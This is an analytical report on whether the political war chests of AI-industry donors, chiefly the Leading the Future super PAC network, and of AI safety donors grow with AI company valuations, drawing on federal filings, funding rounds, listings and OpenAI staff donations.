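# Do the Political Funds of the AI Industry and of AI Safety Donors Grow Together with AI Progress?

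## How AI share values become political money

Two groups of donors in American politics disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI. One group, mostly AI companies and their investors and executives, funds campaigns to keep regulation light. The other funds campaigns to make it stricter, because its members think advanced AI could do severe harm and might even escape human control. Much of the wealth in both groups comes from shares in the companies that build AI, so when those companies become more valuable, donors on both sides get richer.

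The overlap goes back to the early days of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. One of its investors says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* that more than 20 venture capital firms turned down its pitch. Its first money came from people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. The big investment firms came later, and by 2026 at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and its main rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A rise in Anthropic's valuation can therefore enrich both a venture capitalist who wants the federal government to override state AI laws and an early backer who wants it to require safety tests.

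Shares become political money only if their owner can sell them, wants to spend the proceeds on politics, and finds a legal way to do so. The political funds of the AI industry and of AI safety donors therefore do not necessarily rise and fall together.

The *industry side* is the donors and groups that spend to keep AI regulation light or to replace state AI laws with one federal rulebook. It includes Leading the Future, a fund that AI investors and executives finance. The *safety side* is the donors and groups that spend to win stronger safeguards on advanced AI, whether or not they hold shares in AI companies. A side's *war chest* is the money it has raised or firmly committed for politics, usually a small fraction of what its donors own. The *ratio* is the industry side's war chest divided by the safety side's.

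These definitions sort donors by what they want, whereas a common way of counting sorts them by employer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the AI industry's gifts to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million. That total includes gifts from Anthropic, OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic has given to groups that want safeguards, so a total that includes its money cannot be the ratio's numerator. There is still a case for counting these donors together, since a company may profit from the regulation it asks for.

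Donors care about the answer because of mission hedging, which means investing in assets that gain value when one's cause becomes more urgent, so that money is available when it is most useful. A safety donor who keeps AI shares for this reason needs to know whether the same gains also increase the AI industry's political funds.

### From company value to political spending

For a single donor, the path from a company's value to political money comes down to one line of arithmetic:

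*political money = company value × share held × fraction that can be sold × propensity to give + base money*

Each side's total is the sum of its donors' money. The product of the first four terms is *AI-linked money*, which depends on the value of AI company shares. *Base money* would be available whatever AI shares were worth, such as a fortune from an older business or small donations from people with ordinary salaries.

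When a company raises capital, it issues new shares, which reduces the percentage each existing owner holds. Fortune (2026) reported a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reported a valuation of $965 billion after the next round. If that figure includes the $65 billion of new cash, as such figures usually do, the existing owners' stakes were worth $900 billion. The company's valuation had grown about 2.5-fold since February, and the existing owners' holdings about 2.4-fold. The difference is small here, but it adds up over many rounds.

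The fraction that can be sold varies much more. Owners of a private company can sell only when the company allows it or when they find a buyer on the secondary market, where investors buy stock from employees and early backers. A stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) lets them sell more freely, though usually only after a *lock-up*, a period in which insiders may not sell. Until it expires, even a billionaire insider may have little money to donate. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. One lock-up expiry, on August 6, could more than quadruple the number of shares open to trading, according to *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (Brown, 2026).

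*Propensity to give* is the fraction of available wealth that its owner puts into politics. It is the hardest term to predict because it depends on how much the owner fears or wants a particular law, and it can jump within weeks when a bill or a hostile candidate appears. It may also change as wealth grows, so a donor who gives 2% of a $100 million fortune may well not give 2% of $10 billion.

The formula fits companies that give from their own accounts less well. Their cash comes partly from customers and partly from selling new shares, and only the money from new shares follows the share price directly.

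Money passes through four stages: wealth on paper, wealth that can be sold or given, money committed to politics, and money spent. The ratio of industry money to safety money can differ widely from one stage to the next. In an invented example, an AI company is worth $1 trillion. An industry donor owns 1% of it, can sell 60% of that stake, commits 1% of the sellable amount to politics, and has $40 million of base money. A safety donor owns 2%, can sell only 10% of that stake because of a lock-up, commits 2% of the sellable amount, and has $10 million of base money. By election day, the industry donor's groups have spent $80 million and the safety donor's groups $20 million.

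| Stage | Industry donor | Safety donor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth on paper (AI shares) | $10 billion | $20 billion | 0.5 |
| Money that can be sold or given (from those shares) | $6 billion | $2 billion | 3 |
| Money committed to politics | $100 million | $50 million | 2 |
| Money spent | $80 million | $20 million | 4 |

Comparing the two fortunes would show that the safety donor was twice as rich, while counting advertisements would show that the industry donor was four times as strong. Both comparisons would be correct, so a figure for either side means little until one knows its stage. Campaign Legal Center's $180 million, for instance, is a third-stage figure. It counts money that donors had given to political groups by September 2026, whether or not the groups had spent it.

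The example also shows that the end of the lock-up, a date set in the listing contract, can change the ratio more than a trillion dollars of new company value. If the company doubles in value and nothing else changes, the war chests grow to $160 million and $90 million. Neither doubles, because base money stays the same, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. If instead the company's value stays the same and the lock-up ends, so that the safety donor can also sell 60%, the safety war chest grows to $250 million and the ratio falls to 0.4.

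### The legal routes into politics

US law sets different rules for different political funding vehicles, so how much a donor can do with a large fortune depends on which vehicle they choose.

Donations made directly to a candidate's campaign are called *hard money*, and federal law caps how much each donor can give. In the 2025–2026 election cycle, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Companies may not give to federal candidates at all. A billionaire can therefore give a candidate no more hard money than a well-paid engineer can, so the total depends mainly on the number of donors. If 200 employees each give a candidate the maximum, they contribute $1.4 million, enough to be noticed in a House race.

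A *super PAC* is a committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend them on elections. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, so it buys its own advertisements. Campaign Legal Center dates the surge in such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which freed companies to spend on elections independently of candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and these reports are the best source of figures for both sides.

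A *501(c)(4)*, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit. It can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. It generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, which is why its funds are called "dark money". It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name, not its donors. Public totals are therefore lower bounds, and the ratio between the two sides' funds will be off if one side keeps a larger share of its money in such groups.

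Donors can also put cash or shares into a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should receive grants. Legally, the money belongs to the charity that runs the account, and the donor cannot take it back. Federal tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates, so money in the fund cannot go to a campaign or a super PAC. It can pay for research on AI policy, public education and, within limits, lobbying by the charities that receive it.

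Tax rules also favor giving shares that have risen greatly in value to charity rather than to political groups. An owner who gives such shares to a charity avoids capital gains tax and can usually deduct their full value, while a political gift earns no deduction. An AI employee may therefore give away most of a fortune without adding to the safety side's election money. Charitable gifts can still increase political giving indirectly if they cover causes the donor would otherwise have funded with money that can now go to politics, but outsiders can rarely observe this.

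### AI company valuations from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's valuation rose fastest. The company announced a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025. When it listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, it was valued at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On December 4 the shares were 45% above that price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

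OpenAI's valuation started higher and rose less. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026. For the months between March and November, a comparison by the data company PitchBook (2026) implies a valuation of $852 billion, as it gave OpenAI 4.8 points out of 10 for quality and calculated that investors were paying $177.5 billion per point. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

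xAI has had no separate price since SpaceX took it over in February 2026, and most of SpaceX's value may have little to do with AI. South China Morning Post's *SpaceX vaults past Amazon’s market value, briefly topping Microsoft* (2026) recorded its value four days after it listed. For late November the figure comes from the Russian state broadcaster, in RT's *Капитализация Anthropic на пике торгов превысила стоимость SpaceX* (2026), which compared the two listed companies at the close of Anthropic's first trading day.

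| Date | Company | Value | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | Funding round | Company announcement |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $300 billion | Funding round | Company announcement |
| March 2025 | xAI | $80 billion | Merger with the social network X | Musk's announcement |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | Funding round | Company announcement |
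| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | Sale of staff shares | Press reports |
| February 2026 | SpaceX with xAI | $1.25 trillion | Merger | Press reports |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | Funding round | Fortune |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | Private valuation | Calculated from PitchBook |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | Funding round | Fiegerman |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX with xAI | $1.77 trillion | Offer price at listing | Oreskovic |
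| June 16, 2026 | SpaceX with xAI | $2.66 trillion | Market close | South China Morning Post |
| November 6, 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Funding round | Deutscher |
| November 18, 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Offer price at listing | Oreskovic |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | Market close | RT |
| November 19, 2026 | SpaceX with xAI | $1.97 trillion | Market close | RT |
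| December 4, 2026 | Anthropic | About $2.2 trillion | Market price | Calculated from Forlini and RT |

Such figures are less certain than they look. RT multiplied Anthropic's closing price of $97.17 by about 18 billion shares, a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a figure for the same close that implies only about 13.4 billion shares. The gap of some $450 billion probably reflects which shares are counted. Valuations of private companies are even less certain, because a few investors negotiate the price for a small portion of the stock, and that price stands until the next funding round, however much the business changes.

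Even so, the difference in growth between the two leading developers is too large to be an artifact of how their values are measured. From March 2025 to the end of 2026, Anthropic's value grew about 35-fold and OpenAI's about fourfold. The AI boom enriched the owners of both, but proportionally more those of Anthropic, the company that effective altruists had backed first.

### Valuation as a measure of AI progress

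Valuations partly reflect how fast AI is advancing, because better models attract paying customers. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Oreskovic. But a share price is a guess about profits many years away, and it can change for several reasons while the technology stays the same.

Interest rates also affect share prices, because investors discount future profits by the return they could earn elsewhere. At a rate of 4% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $68 today, and at 6% it is worth about $56. A rise of two percentage points therefore cuts the value of that profit by 17%, even without any news about AI. The effect is largest for fast-growing companies, because most of their expected profit lies far in the future.

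An AI company's valuation also depends on which companies it is compared with. Before Anthropic listed, a market report on Euronext named Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX as possible comparisons. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected revenue for the year and the other two at 41.6 times. Using the lower multiple instead of the higher one cuts a valuation by more than a fifth. PitchBook found a similar inconsistency between the two leading developers. It rated Anthropic far above OpenAI for quality, yet investors were paying about 50% more per quality point for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that one of the prices had to be wrong.

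AI progress can lower a company's value by strengthening its competitors. In Forlini's report from December 2026, OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months at an annual rate of about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the company's targets, while a new Google model gained customers and Amazon released a well-received open model. OpenAI had already lowered the valuation it was seeking from investors. On the day the news came out, shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell 12% and shares in the AI chipmaker Nvidia, which also had other problems, fell 8%, while Anthropic's hardly moved. If safety donors hold mainly Anthropic shares and industry donors hold a wider range, a day like that reduces industry donors' wealth relative to safety donors', even though the models available to the public are no worse than the day before.

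Share prices also depend on the mood of investors. SpaceX shares sold for $135 at the listing in June, rose above $225, and were back below $135 by early August, according to Brown. The prospects of AI, or of rockets, are unlikely to have risen and fallen that much in under two months. Opinions of Anthropic's value varied comparably within a single month. In early November, one of its own shareholders reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to Deutscher. Two weeks later, buyers briefly paid prices that valued it at $2.07 trillion, on a day when the main US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. AI shares could just as easily fall sharply while the models kept improving, which would shrink AI-linked money on both sides without making the technology a less urgent political issue.

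Politics in turn affects share prices. When Anthropic filed for its listing in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. The article also mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a national wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. Investors who thought such a law likely would pay much less for the shares. Similarly, a safety campaign that got strict rules passed could reduce its own donors' wealth, and an industry campaign that blocked such rules could increase its donors' wealth before the next election.

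## Leading the Future: a fund raised from AI investors and executives

Leading the Future is the largest network of super PACs campaigning for light regulation of AI. Its backers launched it on August 25, 2025, saying it had $100 million to spend. The backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) also named the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. According to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, a short profile based on Wikipedia, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, held talks with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, before the launch.

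Two political operatives, one from each party, run the network. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described their careers. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future copied. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee.

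The network wants Congress to pass a "national regulatory framework" for AI. The news outlet NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported an earlier attempt to block state laws, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it. A second attempt failed later that year. Leading the Future began its work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its leaders argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China.

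### How the network passes money to its party arms

Donors give mainly to the lead committee, also called Leading the Future, which buys no election advertisements itself. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It gave each of them $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

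This arrangement lets the same donors support candidates in both parties without showing Democratic voters a Republican donor list. Someone who looks up the donors behind a Think Big advertisement finds mostly Leading the Future, and has to look up that committee too to find Andreessen Horowitz. By late November 2026, the network had spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of political money from the technology industry. About half supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million paid for a campaign against one Democrat, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety law in New York. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, joined the network in October to support candidates who favor data centers.

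The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. As NOTUS explains, such a group can run advertisements that name a candidate and criticize their record on AI. As long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

### Announced totals and federal filings

On the day of the launch, the lead committee had received $25.1 million of the announced $100 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company and $100,000 from Perplexity, both on August 22, and $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans on September 12. Including about $200,000 in bank interest, the committee took in $50.3 million by the end of the year.

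The network told NOTUS that its committees and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. Donors gave little directly to the party arms, only $500,000 from Conway to Think Big and $250,000 from Lonsdale's company to American Mission. Including these gifts, the committees that file with the Federal Election Commission received about $51 million in those months, about $74 million less than the network said it had raised.

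Part of the difference is probably money in the nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) calculated that the committees held $49.6 million at the start of 2026. If the network had $70 million, the other $20 million or so was in groups that do not file, chiefly Build American AI. The lead committee gave the nonprofit only $500,000 in 2025, so almost all of that $20 million must have come from donors whose names are not public. NOTUS reported that the committee gave $5 million, but the filing lists a single donation of $500,000.

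Promises probably account for most of what remains. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Andreessen Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February 2026. If the network had already counted both second gifts as raised, its total would be $121 million: $51 million in the committees, $20 million in the nonprofit and $50 million in promises. That is close to the $125 million it announced.

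The next announcement supports this reading. In April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That was about $15 million more than in January, but Andreessen Horowitz alone had paid in $25 million since then. If the January total had included only money received, the April total should have been at least $150 million. The network has published no breakdown, so this is an inference, but counting promises as money raised would explain both totals.

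Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows that the February gift was the only one the lead committee received in those months. The committee paid out $13.4 million over the same period, including $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, and had $51.1 million left. By the end of June it had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had moved $20 million to the party arms in the meantime, so it can have received hardly any new gifts.

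| Date | Total announced by the network | Gifts in federal filings so far | Cash held |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | $100 million | $25.1 million | $25.1 million |
| December 31, 2025 | $125 million | $50.9 million | $39.3 million in the lead committee, $49.6 million in all committees |
| March 31, 2026 | Over $140 million (in April) | $75.9 million | $51.1 million in the lead committee |
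| June 30, 2026 | No new figure | $75.9 million | $31.5 million in the lead committee |
| October 2026 | No new figure | $75.9 million | $34 million in the network |
| Early November 2026 | No new figure | $75.9 million | Just over $20 million in the network |

The October figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, and the November figure comes from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The October figure includes money that the lead committee had already passed to its party arms, so the apparent rise since June is not a sign of new gifts.

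Counting transfers within the network can also inflate the total raised. In July 2026 Citation Needed reported $75.8 million for the three super PACs, which matches the gifts in the filings. By late November its total was $80.8 million, although it listed no new large donor. The extra $5 million probably comes from Think Big, which the tracker now lists as having raised $5.5 million. That equals Conway's $500,000 plus the $5 million that Leading the Future sent Think Big in December 2025, so the later total seems to count the $5 million twice.

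Cash balances leave out what a group has already spent, and not all of that spending went to election advertisements. The network received about $76 million, spent $37 million on races and had about $20 million left, which leaves roughly $19 million for consultants, state campaigns, the nonprofit and other costs. This money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny recounts The Intercept's finding that the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

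The network therefore had at least $76 million for the 2026 elections. The upper limit is harder to set because Brockman told OpenAI staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. If the April total of $140 million included that gift, the maximum was about $115 million. The announced total is almost twice what the filings can confirm, so using it in a comparison with the safety side could overstate the industry's funds.

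The network had a reason to announce a large sum early. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described its strategy, adopted from the crypto industry, of building a huge fund to punish candidates who want strict rules and reward those who do not. A politician deciding how to vote on an AI bill cannot easily tell whether $25 million has been deposited or only promised, so a promise may have some effect even if the donor never pays.

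### Gifts compared with AI valuations

Gifts to the network stopped in 2026, though they should have grown through the year if its income followed the value of AI companies. Almost 99% of the money in the filings arrived on three days: August 22 and September 12, 2025, and February 11, 2026.

| Period | Gifts of $1 million or more | OpenAI's latest valuation | Anthropic's latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
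| August to December 2025 | $50 million | $500 billion | $183 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $25 million | $852 billion | $380 billion |
| April to June 2026 | None | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| July to mid-October 2026 | None | Close to $1 trillion | Close to $1 trillion |

The valuations in the last row are from Campaign Legal Center, which described both companies in September 2026 as worth close to $1 trillion. OpenAI's value had roughly doubled since the network's first autumn, but donors gave no large sums between August and mid-October 2026. If donations had risen in proportion, they would have totaled about $100 million in that period, compared with $50 million a year earlier.

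Three payments from two sets of donors are too few for a statistical test. The election calendar also complicates the comparison, because donors who want to deter hostile candidates need to give before the primaries, so they would give early in the cycle whatever the stock market did. The regular reports behind these totals do not yet cover gifts made after mid-October, so they would miss any that followed Anthropic's listing in November.

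Even so, a lack of money did not limit the network. It had $31.5 million in its lead account in June and did not spend all of it. Bot Mutiny's summary gives only $7.4 million of spending on general election races by October 26, and critics interviewed by Sledge thought the industry had held back because so many voters had come to dislike AI. Donors have little reason to add to a committee that still has unspent money, however rich they have become. In terms of the formula for political money, their propensity to give fell while their wealth probably grew.

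The boom may still have made the first gifts larger. Donors chose the amounts in 2025, after AI valuations had already risen steeply, and might have promised less if AI companies had been worth a tenth as much. The filings do not show whether it did, because they include no comparable fund from before the boom. They do rule out a steady relationship in which each rise in AI share values soon brought the network more money.

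### Where the donors' money comes from

Two-thirds of the money in the filings came from Andreessen Horowitz, in two payments of $25 million each. Citation Needed lists them under the firm, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists them as individual donations by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and notes that such donations may not reflect their company's views. The lists differ because, according to the filings, A16Z Capital Management, LLC made both payments and the committee attributed half of each payment to each founder, as the rules for partnerships require. Each payment therefore appears three times in the itemized list, once in full and twice as a half. Adding the firm's $50 million to the founders' $25 million each counts the money twice.

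It matters who pays because a venture capital firm has two main kinds of income. It charges the investors in its funds an annual management fee, often about 2% of the money they have committed. It also keeps a share of the profits, called carried interest and often 20%, when a fund sells its holdings for more than it paid.

Suppose investors commit $10 billion to a fund, and AI shares in the fund later double its value to $20 billion. The management fee stays at $200 million a year, because it depends on the amount committed. The carried interest rises from zero to $2 billion, although the firm usually can't collect it until the fund sells the shares. A $25 million political gift paid from fees would be base money, at least for a few years. The same gift paid from carried interest would be AI-linked money, to the extent that the profits came from AI companies.

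Management companies typically get their income from fees, so the payer's name suggests that Andreessen Horowitz's gifts depended less on current AI valuations than the firm's reputation as a major AI investor would imply. This evidence is weak, since owners can put other money into a management company or take less out of it. Fees also follow share values with a delay, because a firm whose earlier investments have done well can raise larger funds and charge fees on them for years.

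Public records also do not show how much of the founders' wealth comes from AI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in crypto and many other kinds of technology as well, and it was among Fairshake's largest donors before Leading the Future existed. By April 2026, Follow the Crypto, which tracks political money connected with the crypto industry, had recorded gifts from the firm and its partners to crypto groups and to committees of both parties. Federal filings list a donor's name, address, employer and occupation, but not the source of the donor's money, and private venture firms do not have to publish their profits by sector.

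The founders were also interested in politics before this network existed. In 2023 Horowitz wrote that the firm's partners would support candidates who favored an "optimistic, technology-enabled future" and oppose "misguided" regulation of technology, as Fortune (2024) reported. When he and Andreessen decided to support Donald Trump's campaign in 2024, they planned to give personally rather than through the firm. In 2025 and 2026 the money for Leading the Future came from the firm's management company, although it still legally counts as theirs.

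The Brockmans' $25 million has a more obvious connection with AI, since Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, but he was previously an executive at the payments company Stripe, and the filing does not show which shares, if any, the couple sold. Perplexity's $100,000 is the only gift from an AI developer itself. Conway and Lonsdale have long invested in many kinds of technology companies, and their gifts make up 1% of the total.

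These facts give a rough range for the share of the network's money that depended on the value of AI companies. The share was a third if only the gifts from the Brockmans and Perplexity were AI-linked, and 99% if Andreessen Horowitz's gifts were too. Suppose AI shares lost half their value before the donors decided how much to give, and the donors still gave the same fraction of their wealth. The fund would shrink by about 17% in the first case and about 50% in the second. The true share is probably in between, but any forecast of how a crash would affect the industry side has to allow for the whole range.

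### Money for the 2028 elections

Leading the Future's clearest resource for 2028 is its unspent money. Super PACs may keep such money for later elections, so it can begin the next campaign with about $20 million, not much less than the $25.1 million it had at its launch. The money is in cash, so a fall in AI shares would not reduce it.

New gifts are less certain. Brockman told staff in June 2026 that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", which leaves open what they might do in another election. Any promise by Andreessen and Horowitz would not appear in federal filings, because committees report gifts only after receiving them. Their firm made its first payment more than 14 months before the 2026 vote. If it follows the same timetable, it will give for the 2028 election by late summer 2027, and the public may not learn of the gift until the committee files its year-end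 report in January 2028.

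## OpenAI: the president and the staff fund opposite sides

OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, supplied a third of Leading the Future's money, while some OpenAI employees have given to candidates and groups on the other side. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so a rise in the company's value makes both Brockman and the employees richer. The company's value more than doubled between autumn 2025 and November 2026. During that period, some employees began giving large sums and the Brockmans stopped doing so.

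### The Brockmans' gifts as a share of their wealth

Leading the Future said the couple would give it $50 million in two equal parts, and they paid the first $25 million in September 2025. That month they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Brockman's largest political gift before that was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to WIRED reporting repeated by longform.social. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without shares, so the couple could hardly have made the later gifts without the company's growth.

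The gift to MAGA Inc. is hard to assign to a side. Brockman has said he gives to influence AI policy and not to help a party, and Trump has signed an executive order against state AI laws. But MAGA Inc. supports Trump's whole program, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The comparisons below therefore count only the money for Leading the Future as industry money.

In spring 2026, Brockman testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, which is the best public figure available. Investors then valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so that was about 3.5% of the company. If he owned the same percentage in autumn 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, his stake was worth about $17.6 billion when the couple made their gifts. The $50 million they gave to the two super PACs was 0.28% of that, and the half that went to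 Leading the Future was 0.14%.

The second $25 million would have been an even smaller share of the stake than the first, about 0.08% in 2026. To give Leading the Future the same share as in 2025, the couple would have needed to give about $43 million, but they gave nothing. Even if the stake were worth only a tenth of Brockman's figure, the $50 million would be less than 2% of it, so they probably didn't stop for lack of wealth.

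### Why the second $25 million did not arrive

In February 2026, Leading the Future told The New York Times that the second payment would come in the first quarter. It had not come by the end of June, according to Stan's summary of the newspaper's reporting.

At a meeting in May, OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, about Leading the Future, according to an article from the business magazine Inc. that the Center for Political Accountability (2026) republished. Lehane had told WIRED that he helped set up the network and generally consulted with Brockman on his political giving, but did not take part in the network's daily work. Some employees saw the Brockmans' gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said in an interview in May that he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions.

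On June 1, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group represented its views. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day, according to Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to the staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He had been thinking about how to "turn the ship" on it, according to a longer version of the message in Yildirim (2026), *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. In the same message, he said he and his wife had no plans to give more.

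Brockman told his staff about the decision before the New York primary in late June, but the public found out on September 30, when The New York Times published parts of the message. News reports therefore made the decision look as if it came from the last weeks of the campaign.

Lovely credits the employees for the cancellation in the headline, while Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that rivals Leading the Future, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The order of events mostly fits this explanation. However, the payment was already at least a month late when employees confronted Lehane, so something else may have delayed it. Leading the Future also had plenty of unspent money and did not urgently need the payment. Brockman was writing to the people who had complained, so he had a reason to mention their discomfort and leave out other motives. Staff pressure probably helped get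 the late payment canceled, but the messages do not prove that it was the only cause.

The network was also becoming less welcome to the politicians it wanted to help. Yildirim described an open letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign workers asked party leaders to refuse its money. Dayen (2026) wrote in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest people were holding back their money because it might hurt candidates more than it helped them.

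Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in an interview with Politico published on October 5. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, he said that the AI industry's spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. He did not expect political money to make people like the technology more, and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. He also distanced himself from the investors who were paying to block strict rules.

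Altman was talking mainly about public opinion. A super PAC can fail to make AI popular and still defeat a candidate, so his remark is weak evidence about the effect of the advertisements. It is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders had come to see such spending as a burden. Their policy was also changing. By the time of the interview, Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, however, that Altman still saw significant differences between the two companies on regulation. These changes came after Brockman's message and cannot explain it, but they make him less likely to resume his gifts.

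### What OpenAI employees gave

The San Francisco news site Mission Local searched federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for donors who worked at OpenAI. It found that the largest donors among Brockman's employees had given to the safety side.

| Recipient | Amount from OpenAI employees | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for AI safeguards | $205,000 | 2 |
| Dream NYC, a committee supporting Alex Bores | $200,000 | 1 |
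| Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress in San Francisco | $93,000 | 17 |
| Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in New York | $86,000 | 16 |
| Senator Mark Warner | $18,000 | Not given |

Wiener wrote a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed, and Warner introduced a federal one. Altman gave Warner $7,000, which is not included in the table.

The gifts come to about $600,000, and two-thirds of that came from two or three people. The number is two if Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who gave the $200,000 to Dream NYC, was also one of the two donors to Guardrails Alliance. The gifts to Bores's and Wiener's campaigns were spread more evenly because the law limits their size. They averaged about $5,400 a donor, not far below the $7,000 limit, and came from at most 33 people in a company with thousands of employees. The filings therefore show what a few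 committed donors wanted, but are weak evidence of the staff's opinions as a whole.

In July 2026, the Inc. article reported that seven current employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. This differs from Mission Local's count, but both can be right if five of the seven gave small sums that Mission Local's search missed or that arrived after June. Two donors would still have supplied about 95% of the money.

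The Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future was about 40 times the total on Mission Local's list. They withheld another $25 million. If pressure from employees stopped that payment, the staff changed the ratio of industry to safety money far more by objecting to it than by donating themselves.

### Limits of the employer field

Donors to federal committees state their employer and occupation, and journalists search those entries for company names. This method misses people who leave the field blank, describe themselves as self-employed or write the company's name in an unusual way. A spouse's gift appears under the spouse's employer. Small gifts may not appear, because campaigns do not have to name donors who give $200 or less in an election cycle.

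A donor's employer also doesn't reliably show whether the donor owns shares. The count of OpenAI donors leaves out someone who left the company in 2024 with a fortune in its stock, but includes a new employee who gives $500 from a salary. The employees' $600,000 could therefore be AI-linked money, base money or a mixture.

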